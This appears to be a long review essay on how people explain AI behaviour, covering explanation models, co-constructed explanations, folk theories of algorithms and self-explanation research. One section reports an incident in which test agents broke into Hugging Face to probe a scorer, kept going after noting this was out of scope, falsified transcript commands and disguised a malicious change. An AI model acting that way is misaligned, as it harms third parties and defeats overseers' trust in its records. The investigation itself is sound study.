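Miller describes explanations as social because people tailor them to what they think the listener believes. This affects what they leave out as well as what they say. Mueller and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation to argue that choosing what not to explain is critical. A person who hears an explanation of something they already understand may wrongly conclude that they have missed something.

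Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) express these ideas as a mathematical model in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*. Bob asks why something happened, and Alice explains. Bob's mental model, m, gives each event e a probability, p(e | m). If that probability is very low, the event surprises him and there is a fixed chance that he asks "why?" He hardly ever asks about events that do not surprise him.

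Alice first works backwards from Bob's behaviour to his mental model, using Bayes' rule:

p(m | what Bob asked and did not ask) ∝ p(what Bob asked and did not ask | m) × p(m)

Bob's silences are also evidence of what he believes. Suppose Alice is walking Bob to a convenience store. She heads east and he says nothing, but when she turns south he asks why. He may not know that a shop called West-Mart is closed, or he may wrongly think that Alice needs cash. If he did not know that West-Mart was closed, the eastward step should already have surprised him. If the two errors were equally likely at first and Bob asks half the time when he is surprised, his earlier silence makes it twice as likely that he is wrong about the cash as about West-Mart.

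Alice then chooses a statement, u, by weighing its value against its cost:

value of u = expected sum, over the present and later events, of γ^(t′−t) × p(event at t′ | m after hearing u)

Here t is the time of Bob's question and t′ is the time of each event. A statement is valuable if it makes current and future events less surprising to Bob. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later events less weight. A statement's cost rises with its length and with the number of things in it that Bob already knows. Chandra and colleagues call the second part a social cost, because telling people what they know can seem condescending. Alice is more likely to choose a statement the better it scores, but she does not always choose the best one.

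To test the model, Chandra and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them maps of Alice's walks. Up to four unusual conditions could apply, such as a parade closing Main Street or a strike at the bank. Participants ticked the facts Alice should mention. The researchers compared these choices with the predictions of the full model and of versions with a part removed or changed, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect fit.

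| Version of the model | Fit (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice always assumes Bob knows of nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but Alice also reasons about how Bob will interpret her words | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

The social cost mattered most, which supports the point about what not to explain. Participants almost never had Alice tell Bob something he already knew. They also anticipated what would confuse him later. When Bob asked why they were walking east, the direct answer was that Alice needed cash and the bank was closed, but participants added that Main Street was closed too, because otherwise the walk back would puzzle him.

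Inferring what Bob in particular believed improved the fit very little, since a version of Alice who made the same assumption about every Bob fit almost as well. That may be because the town was so simple, with 16 possible mental models and a strong presumption that Bob expected nothing unusual. Users of a medical system differ far more in what they know. Because Bob was fictional, the experiment shows what people consider a good explanation, not whether it would improve anyone's mental model.

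### Explanations that two people build

Bob asks a question and then waits for the answer. Gilbert argued in 1989 that an explanation should emerge from a dialogue in which both sides negotiate it, rather than reach the user "full-formed". TRR 318, a research centre on explainability at Paderborn and Bielefeld universities, has made a similar idea its central approach. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* calls it "co-constructive interaction". Katharina Rohlfing and others set out the idea in 2021, arguing that the two people settle what needs explaining as they talk, and that this can change as the listener learns more. This goes further than Miller, who says that explanations are part of a conversation but still calls them a transfer of knowledge.

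In the Paderborn dissertation *Adaptive Explanations*, Fisher (2025) tests how much listeners contribute to explanations. In one study, one person in each of 51 pairs explained the board game Quarto to the other. Players take turns placing 16 pieces on a four-by-four board. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and hollow or solid. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share a feature, but the opponent chooses each piece the player places.

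Fisher and her colleagues divided the content into small topics, such as the height of the pieces. On average, explainers mentioned 49 per cent of the topics and listeners 20 per cent. Listeners were the first to raise a topic 212 times, or about four times per conversation, and explainers took up 81 per cent of these topics, usually immediately. The number of topics a listener introduced ranged from zero to ten. The order of topics also varied, although pairs tended to start with the game in general and finish with tips.

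These figures show that listeners influence what an explanation covers, but not by how much, since the explainer might have raised many of the same topics unprompted. They also do not show that taking part helps listeners understand more.

Another of Fisher's studies comes closer to that question. Twenty people each told a partner about unfamiliar objects, including tools and musical instruments, and the partner later took a test on the objects' names. The partners asked 29 questions on average and judged 80 per cent of the name-and-picture pairs correctly, where guessing would have given about 50 per cent. Only questions about names were linked to better scores, and only when the objects were in view. This result is narrow because the test was about names, and the people who asked more may simply have been keener to learn. Tutoring experiments provide stronger evidence on whether taking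 part helps.

According to TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning*, people explaining technical objects consider their listeners' interests but still focus mainly on how the objects work. In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different focus would help. They trained five student assistants to explain Quarto while posing as ordinary participants. Some of the 104 listeners heard mainly about the pieces and rules, others mainly about goals and strategy, and a third group heard about both, with explicit links between them. For example, an explainer might point out how the rule about choosing the opponent's piece makes certain tactics possible.

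Listeners' knowledge of the game did not differ significantly between the groups. When asked to choose the right answer in pictured game situations, those who had heard the linked explanation did better than the other two groups combined. The difference was small, accounting for about 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores. The result is also fragile, because the difference was not significant at the usual threshold when the three groups were compared separately, and the six-question test did not measure the skill very consistently. The length of the explanations probably does not account for the difference, since the strategy explanations were the longest, at about eight and a half minutes, yet produced no better understanding than the four-and-a-half-minute explanations of the rules.

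If the result holds up, it suggests that people can know how a system works and still be poor at using it. According to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), how much of each kind of understanding an explanation should aim for depends on the explainer's goal and the situation. For example, someone playing a game needs to be able to win it, while someone selling it only needs to be able to describe it.

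In the first third of the recorded conversations, listeners in all three groups talked about rules and strategy in similar proportions. Later, those who had heard mostly about the rules talked more about the rules. What listeners bring up therefore depends partly on what the explainer has already said. If a system treats users' questions as a direct guide to their needs, it may be responding to the emphasis of its own earlier explanations.

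### What a one-way display can reproduce

A display can offer a contrast if its designers can guess which foil most users have in mind. The navigation app could show "Avoiding the toll on the ring road" beside its route, and Maya would have her answer without asking. The display can also give only one or two causes, omit what most users know, connect how the system works with how to use it, and explain the next likely surprise in advance. The results from Alice's town suggest that one well-chosen default explanation can help a lot when users start from the same assumptions.

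When they don't, the designers need some way to tell users apart. An expert system from 1980 called BLAH recorded what it assumed the user knew and left that out of its explanations. It also let users ask why it chose one recommendation over another. But Gilbert doubted that systems could build detailed pictures of individual users. Programs gathered so little information about a person during a typical session that they could only sort users into crude types, such as "naive" and "expert".

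A fixed display cannot use a user's reply to correct a wrong guess. Tom corrected himself because Maya said she already knew about the crash, but a driver who says the same to a screen gets the same message as before. The display also cannot take up a topic that the user raises, try a different explanation or detect when the user has had enough. Losing this feedback can greatly increase errors. Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other at all during a joint task made eight times as many errors as pairs who could.

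Bielefeld University's *Developing explanations together* (2025) describes explaining that adapts to how a person reacts, and new instruments for measuring whether the person understood or was left confused. Conversational interfaces could supply some of the missing feedback if people use them. Gilbert reports that explanation was common throughout recorded conversations between people but rare when people used computers, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer's part. In his account, users first try to explain a surprising output to themselves and ask the system only when they fail. He suspected that many did not ask even then, because they did not expect a helpful answer.

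## How do people explain what an AI system did when it offers no explanation?

Most people who use an AI system have to explain its behaviour themselves. Social media apps rarely show why a post came first in a feed, and a car may brake on an empty road without displaying a reason. Users build an explanation from what they can see, much as someone who finds a wet kitchen floor would. That person can go upstairs and check the pipe, but few users can look inside an AI system, so a wrong explanation may last for years.

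### Feeds that nobody thought to explain

In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published a study of 40 Facebook users, subtitled *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*. They showed each participant their friends' posts alongside the smaller set that Facebook's algorithm had selected for display. Twenty-five of the 40 had not known that an algorithm determined which posts they saw.

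These users had often explained the missing posts by assuming that their friends had decided to exclude them. One participant had seen nothing from a particular friend and concluded that they were not very close. The explanation was wrong but plausible, because people do drift apart. These users also didn't think of an algorithm as a possible cause, so they had no other explanation to compare it with.

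Facebook's users also had nothing to prompt them to look for an explanation, since a post that never appears does not surprise anyone. Many were surprised and angry only when the researchers showed them what they had missed. People who start looking for explanations when something surprises them will tend to overlook whatever a system leaves out.

Once people know that an algorithm is involved, they readily theorize about it. In a second paper, *Folk Theories of Social Feeds* (2016), Eslami and colleagues described ten folk theories, ordinary users' informal accounts of how a system works. Some users thought the feed favoured friends whose posts they liked and commented on. Others thought it favoured posts popular with everyone, or chose posts at random. Users also made plans based on their theories. If a user likes a friend's posts in order to see more of them, and then does see more, this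 is only a weak test of the theory, because the friend may have posted more that week.

### Drivers who explain a car to one another

Driver assistance produces much stronger triggers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises, and its mistakes can be frightening. *When Self-Driving Fails* (2022), by Anne Linja, Tauseef Mamun and Shane Mueller, examined social media posts about problems with the feature. Drivers described trouble with lane-keeping and "phantom braking", in which the car slows although the driver sees no obstacle. Other drivers replied with explanations and workarounds.

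In these exchanges, one person describes something surprising the system did and another suggests a cause. Suppose a driver writes that the car brakes under a certain bridge, and someone answers that the cameras are mistaking the bridge's shadow for an object. The driver can test this explanation by going back on a cloudy day, whereas most Facebook users couldn't test theirs. But the test isn't conclusive, because if the car doesn't brake, the reason may be the missing shadow or a software update installed overnight.

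Linja and colleagues hoped that such posts could help new drivers anticipate problems. Even a false explanation can do this, because a driver who expects the car to brake at the bridge is safer whether or not shadows cause the braking. But a driver who wrongly blames shadows will also expect trouble in the wrong places, such as under trees. We can't tell from the posts how many of the explanations were correct, as checking them would require access to Tesla's software. The posts also overrepresent failures, since few people write about an uneventful drive.

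### Watching an agent play a game

Games make it easier to study how people examine an AI system because viewers can replay every move. In 2018 Sean Penney, Jonathan Dodge, Margaret Burnett and others published *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*. StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight on a map too large to see all at once. Pairs of experienced players watched a recorded match and tried to assess one of the competitors, which the researchers had told them was an AI.

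Participants mostly asked what was happening, and much less often why. They missed events that mattered to them and reluctantly ignored others because they could not follow everything. The plausibility transition model starts after a person has noticed a surprising event, but these viewers first had to find the event, which took much of their effort. Since both competitors were in fact human professionals, the study can show how people search for an explanation of an agent's behavior, but not whether they find the right one.

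People also differ in how they search for evidence about an AI system. In *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022), participants ranked altered versions of an agent that played a four-in-a-row game. Some sampled the agents evenly, while others concentrated on the current favourite. Some watched many games, while others went through individual games thoroughly. Two people could therefore rank the same agents differently partly because they had watched different games.

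Burnett's group also measured what people learn about an agent just by watching it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people without AI expertise watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. One group saw only the game. The others also saw maps of which parts of the game influenced the agent, bars showing its predicted future score, or both.

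The researchers then scored each person's mental model of the agent. Only the group with both displays scored significantly better than the group with neither display. People who only watched the game may have understood the agent about as well as those with one display, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

Another of the group's experiments comes closer to measuring an error rate. Dodge reports that participants looked for faults in a game-playing agent with ten known bugs. Half of them followed a routine called After-Action Review for AI, which is based on the debriefings soldiers hold after an exercise and took participants repeatedly through what had happened, why, and how. The others worked without it.

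| | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug | 18% | 12% |

People who worked without the routine found less than one bug each on average, and nearly 90% of their reports matched none of the ten known bugs. Some of those reports may have described other real weaknesses. Participants could also consult explanatory displays, so this was not a pure test of unaided explaining. Even so, the results suggest that people watching an agent notice many things that seem wrong to them but seldom identify the actual fault. The routine helped by making people ask the same questions at every stage, whether or not anything had surprised them.

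### Why did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise specifies a program and a weakness in it, which an agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. No agent told a person what it was doing or why, so people had to use records to reconstruct the agents' motives, meaning the goals that best account for what the agents did and wrote.

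In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". This explanation was plausible because the agents were taking a test, they had reason to think that Hugging Face held the answers, and stealing answers is a familiar way to cheat. Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the incident, reports having assumed the same thing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

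Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards its next step.

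These records made the story about stolen answers less plausible. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise, so they had little need to steal any.

The investigators attributed the agents' actions to a mistaken belief. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in an unintended way. Many of them had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

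Klein and colleagues explain the Air France crash in the same way. The pilot's steep climb makes sense if we suppose he believed the aircraft could not stall, just as the break-in makes sense given what the agents expected of the scorer. We have better evidence of the agents' belief, because they wrote it down many times, whereas Klein and colleagues had to infer the pilot's. A chain of thought may not report what produced an action, but these agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and the investigators found no sign that they had doctored it.

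Two readers discussed why the agents held the belief on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One suggested that the agents had made the scorer up. The other replied that ExploitGym's public code does penalize flags obtained in unintended ways, so the agents' assumption was reasonable but false. The first reader agreed.

### Weighing the motives

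To compare motives, the investigators had an AI system label every reason it found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
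| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI system also picked a main motive for each agent. It chose interest in the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. METR cautions that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see another's attempt in order to learn how the scorer had treated it.

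The table supports shifting the emphasis of OpenAI's first account more than reversing it. Cotra states the conclusion more firmly, writing that most of the agents were trying to learn about the scorer, "not to get answer keys". The news site iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* simplifies the story further, giving the agents a single motive and a personality trait in its headline.

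In the transcripts, agents often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and vaguely hoped to find something worth sharing. One agent that became a leading coordinator wanted the logs of earlier attempts at its exercise. It reasoned that the logs might contain something new even if all of those attempts had failed, that it had plenty of budget left, and that it could help the "broader ecosystem". In the plausibility transition model, people look for a cause sufficient to produce each step. About 700 agents were involved, and many acted on several weak reasons at once, so a story that gave a sufficient cause for every step would probably oversimplify what happened.

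METR's investigators also had to consider whether the agents had misunderstood the rules. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of what the agents thought was allowed. They found many statements that the activity was out of bounds, and no agent that had concluded the break-in was part of the exercise. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This is good evidence against an innocent misunderstanding, at least for the agents in the samples.

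### What the investigators could and could not test

The investigators put more effort into checking whether their records were complete than into testing the motive. On the first visit they had about 80 transcripts, then 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three of those agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author.

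The investigators used the fuller records to correct several mistakes. For example, they had taken "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. They also found that some of the transcripts were unreliable. In at least 96 of them, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. Accident investigators do not usually have to consider whether the system they are studying has altered its own records. The cases found were small and obvious trials, apparently meant for the scorer and not for human readers, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

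Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents analyse it, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Most of these agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The labels in the table of motives came from the same kind of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

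The most informative test would have been to give the same model the same exercises, tell it that nobody would examine how it obtained the flag, and see whether it still attacked. If the preferred explanation is right, most of the agents should just submit their flags. The investigators could not run this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, and had closed it even to its own researchers. Readers on LessWrong criticized this restriction, the narrow list of permitted questions, and OpenAI's right to redact the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

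The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily, but the investigators could not pursue this possibility. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries into serious incidents to cover the motives and their origins in training and deployment.

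In the plausibility transition model, people stop looking for an explanation when their story satisfies them, but METR's investigators stopped when they ran out of time. Their published account has gaps. For instance, they never found out why a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment early on 12 July.

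## Do people understand more when they build the explanation themselves?

People who have to explain an AI system for themselves often get it wrong, as Facebook users did when they blamed their friends for posts missing from their feeds. But educational psychologists have found since the 1980s that students often learn more by working out an explanation than by only reading one, even if some of what they work out is false. There are fewer experiments with AI advice, and they are more recent. Their results depend on how much thinking the system leaves to the user.

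### Students who explain to themselves

A worked example in a physics textbook lists the steps of a solution but seldom gives the reasons for them. It may treat a knot in a string as the body that the forces act on without explaining why. In *Self-explanations* (1989), Michelene Chi and others recorded eight college students talking about what they understood as they studied three such examples. The researchers counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text, which excluded paraphrases. The four students who later solved problems best averaged 82 per cent correct and had produced about 15 self-explanations per example, compared with 46 per cent and about three for the other four.

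Good students may explain more, so explaining could be a sign of ability rather than a cause of learning. To test this, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders, aged about 13, to explain each of the 101 sentences in a passage on the circulatory system, while ten others read the passage twice (*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, 1994). Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 among those who reread, based on tests before and after the reading.

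On the hardest questions the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions was why the pulmonary vein, which carries blood from the lungs to the heart, has no valve. Students read in the passage that valves stop blood from flowing backwards, but they had to infer that the lungs are close enough to the heart for its pumping to keep the blood moving in the right direction.

One girl read that the septum divides the heart into two sides, one pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. Using everyday knowledge, she concluded that the septum must be like a wall that keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing, which the passage had not mentioned. About 30 per cent of the self-explanations connected a sentence with something the student already knew, and 41 per cent connected it with an earlier sentence. Chi and colleagues argue that no textbook could spell out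 all such connections without becoming ridiculously long. Machine-generated explanations have the same limitation, since their readers must also make many connections to information that isn't on the screen.

Many of the students' explanations were wrong. The four who explained most produced an average of 87 each, about 26 of them incorrect, yet all four ended with a correct mental model of the circulation. According to Lombrozo, Chi's group suggests that putting a mistaken assumption into words makes it easier to notice and repair. A textbook helps with this because a later sentence may contradict the mistake. A driver with a false theory about why a car brakes could wait much longer for a correction.

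The experiment has two weaknesses besides its size. The students who explained spent about two hours and five minutes on the passage, compared with an hour and six minutes for the others. An experimenter also asked the explaining students about the purpose of 22 parts of the circulatory system and followed up on vague answers, so they received guidance on what to think about as well as encouragement to explain.

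### Explaining compared with being told

The effect has held up in a much larger body of research. A 2018 meta-analysis, included in Bisra's dissertation *Inducing self-explanation* (2020), pooled 69 comparisons with 5,917 learners, from children to adults. Prompting people to self-explain had an overall effect of g = 0.55, where g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the prompted group would do better than about 71 per cent of the comparison group.

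The size of the advantage depended on what the comparison group did.

| Comparison group | Number of comparisons | Advantage of self-explaining (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Received no additional explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| Received an explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| Used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| More than one of these | 15 | 0.46 |

The comparison with people who received an explanation matters most for explainable AI. According to what Robert Hausmann and Kurt VanLehn called the "coverage hypothesis", self-explaining works only because it supplies content missing from the material. If that were true, students would learn just as much from a teacher who supplied the same content. The advantage of 0.35 counts against this, as do the preliminary results of LearnLab's *Hausmann Study*, which was designed to separate the act of explaining from the content of the explanation.

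The average comes from only six comparisons, and its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.18 and 0.53. The advantage is also only about half as large as the advantage over no explanation, which suggests that people can get a good part of the benefit from being told. Individual studies also disagree. Bisra cites one in which students did equally well with either method on tests of retention and transfer, but those who received explanations did better on inference questions. In another, students learned most when they compared their own explanations with ones they were given.

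In 2010, Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl pooled 21 experiments on adding explanations to worked examples. The explanations helped only slightly on average, but they helped more with understanding concepts than with learning procedures. In the six studies that compared them with prompting learners to explain the examples themselves, the supplied explanations had no advantage.

Silke Schworm and Renkl combined the methods in 2006 by prompting learners to explain and letting them request an explanation if they got stuck. These learners learned less than learners who had only the prompts, perhaps because they had no reason to think hard when an explanation was one click away. Prompts that ask people to choose an explanation from a list may also demand too little thought. They had no clear effect in the meta-analysis, although only two studies used them.

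### Tutors who stopped explaining

In *Learning from Human Tutoring* (2001), Chi and others tested whether tutors' explanations are what make tutoring effective, again with the circulatory system as the subject. In one study, they told tutors to prompt students without explaining anything or giving feedback on answers. These students learned just as much as those whose tutors had taught as they liked.

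These students could still get explanations from a text, and they read more of it than the other students did. How much they gained from it depended on how well they could read. The tutors also still chose what to ask. The study therefore shows that a tutor can hold back explanations without harm when the student has another source of them and someone to direct the effort, both of which many users of AI systems lack.

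Chi and colleagues also cite Noreen Webb's 1989 review of 19 studies in which students learned mathematics or computing in small groups. Students who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations was seldom linked to higher achievement. Able students may volunteer more explanations, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the tutoring experiment.

### When explaining gets in the way

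Explaining can also make people learn less. *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), by Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder, describes two experiments on learning to sort objects and people into categories. When a pattern had exceptions, learners who explained why items belonged to their categories did worse than learners who did not. Explaining led them to look for a broad rule and apply it to cases it did not fit.

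Suppose a radiologist reviews ten scans that a classifier misread, eight of which came from the same scanner. If asked to explain the errors, the radiologist may conclude that the scanner caused them and pay little attention to the other two scans. A colleague who only memorized the ten cases would remember that the classifier also misread scans from other scanners. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, point out that AI models may also rely on accidental correlations in their data. People who look for the rule behind such a model's behaviour could form a false belief about the world.

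Children are drawn to neat explanations from an early age. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which children saw two events that could have had one common cause or two separate ones. Five-year-olds who had to explain the events were more likely to infer a common cause than five-year-olds who only had to report them. Four-year-olds guessed in both conditions, and six-year-olds preferred the common cause whether or not they had to explain.

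Explaining still helps in general, but these results show that the benefit depends on what there is to learn. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) refers to a growing number of studies in which prompts to self-explain improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. Explaining can help someone learn the general principle, but studying the exceptions one by one may be a better way to remember them.

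### The illusion of explanatory depth

A person who feels they already understand something has no reason to start explaining it, and that feeling is often mistaken. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out in steps:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
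2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

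One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Someone who uses a navigation app every day could easily mistake that familiarity for knowing how it chooses routes.

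People under this illusion may never notice the gap in their understanding, which weakens the case for relying on them to explain things unprompted. But trying to explain something is useful even when the attempt fails. Someone who tries and fails to explain a zipper learns that they don't know how it works. Receiving a ready-made explanation may have the opposite effect. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are especially prone to overrate their understanding when they watch an explanation, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the possibility that easy access to AI answers will make people feel they understand more than they do.

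### Learning from an AI adviser

The most direct evidence on AI advice comes from *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022). Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. The 24 questions, in mixed order, covered eight facts three times each: once to test what the person already knew, once with some form of help, and once to test whether they had learned the fact.

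In each of three experiments, everyone received three forms of help, each for different facts. Two did not involve AI. After answering, people learned either whether they were right or both whether they were right and the relevant fact. The third came from the "Meal Assistant", which participants believed was an AI system that was usually right. In reality the researchers had written its advice, and it was always right. Its design differed between the experiments:

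- In the first, it recommended a meal and gave the relevant fact before people chose.
- In the second, people chose first, then saw the recommendation and the fact and could change their answer.
- In the third, it gave the fact without a recommendation, and people had to work out which meal it favoured.

The researchers scored improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

change = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

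Someone who goes from 50 to 75 per cent correct has a change of 0.5. If the score falls, the drop is divided by the first score. "Immediate benefit" uses the score on the questions answered with help, and "learning" uses the score on the final questions, answered without help.

| Experiment | Form of help | Immediate benefit | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Right or wrong | 0.17 | 0.19 |
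| | Right or wrong, plus the fact | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| | AI recommendation and fact | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 2 (268 people) | Right or wrong | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| | Right or wrong, plus the fact | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| | Own choice, then AI recommendation and fact | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 3 (221 people) | Right or wrong | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| | Right or wrong, plus the fact | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| | AI fact only | 0.42 | 0.34 |

All three versions of the Meal Assistant helped people make better choices while they were using it. But when it recommended a choice, people learned no more than they did from being told whether their own choice was right, even though the fact they needed was on the screen. They learned more only when it gave them the fact and left the choice to them. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

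They had expected people to learn in the second experiment too, because earlier research had found that making people commit to an answer first reduces overreliance. People did change wrong answers to right ones, but they may have simply accepted the recommendation. The idea for the third experiment came partly from research on navigation aids by Sanorita Dey and others. People whose map showed where they were, but had no arrows for when to turn, found their way just as well as people whose map had arrows, and learned more about their surroundings.

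Nobody in these experiments saw a recommendation without a fact, so the results cannot show what the explanation added to the advice. The three versions of the Meal Assistant were never tested in the same experiment. Each was compared with the same two alternatives, so the contrast between them is fairly convincing but indirect. And because the Meal Assistant never made a mistake, the results do not show how people would cope with a false explanation and no recommendation.

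More fundamentally, participants in the third experiment received an explanation and inferred a decision from it, rather than building the explanation themselves. The inference took a single step once they had spotted the avocado. They also learned about food, not about the Meal Assistant. The experiment supports leaving people some of the reasoning to do, but it provides little evidence about whether this would help them form a better mental model of an AI system.

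People who were told the fact after answering, along with whether they had been right, learned about as much as those who had to infer the answer. In the second experiment people also answered first, but the system then offered its view as advice and never confirmed which answer was correct. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own performance more carefully than optional information, and that they may take a human expert's explanation more seriously than an AI's.

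Another approach is for the system to predict the mistake a user is likely to make and explain why its own choice is better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares this with explanations that contrast the system's choice with a random alternative. Learning scores were 0.47 with predicted mistakes and 0.41 with random alternatives, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the system's advice was poor, people who saw contrasts with predicted mistakes had the same overreliance score, 0.58, as people who saw ordinary one-sided explanations. An explanation can apparently improve people's skills without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

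Most research on AI advice gives people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI. Researchers told participants how their decisions had turned out in only six of them. People who never find out whether the system was right cannot easily learn when to trust it, so the way researchers have tested human–AI teams may partly explain why many have performed disappointingly.

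Researchers again tested evidence without recommendations in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026). In the study, 290 people judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported it. One of the five groups could explore evidence but saw no recommendation. The main measures were how well people distinguished cases with the theme from cases without it, and how readily they answered yes. These measures describe the quality of people's judgements during the task, but a test of learning would have to examine what they could do later without the system.

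### Who gains, and at what cost

Prompts to self-explain seem to help weaker students as well as stronger ones. Among the students Chi and colleagues prompted, the five with the highest school test scores and the five with the lowest both gained about 30 points. Willingness to think hard may matter more. Gajos and Mamykina used a questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy mental effort. When the Meal Assistant gave only the fact, people who enjoyed effort had a learning score of 0.39, and the rest scored 0.26. The two groups did not differ reliably when they received feedback after answering. The two studies' results may differ partly because an experimenter sat with Chi's students and kept asking them for explanations, while nobody pressed the people choosing meals.

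Explaining usually takes longer than reading, and some of its apparent benefit may come from the extra time. In the studies that Bisra analysed, the effect was 0.72 where self-explaining took longer than the alternative and 0.41 where the times were similar. The difference was not statistically significant, and most studies did not report times for each group. In one experiment on primary school mathematics, children who spent the extra time on more practice problems did about as well as children who explained. Mathematics studies also provide much more evidence of gains on immediate tests than of lasting gains or gains in ordinary classrooms.

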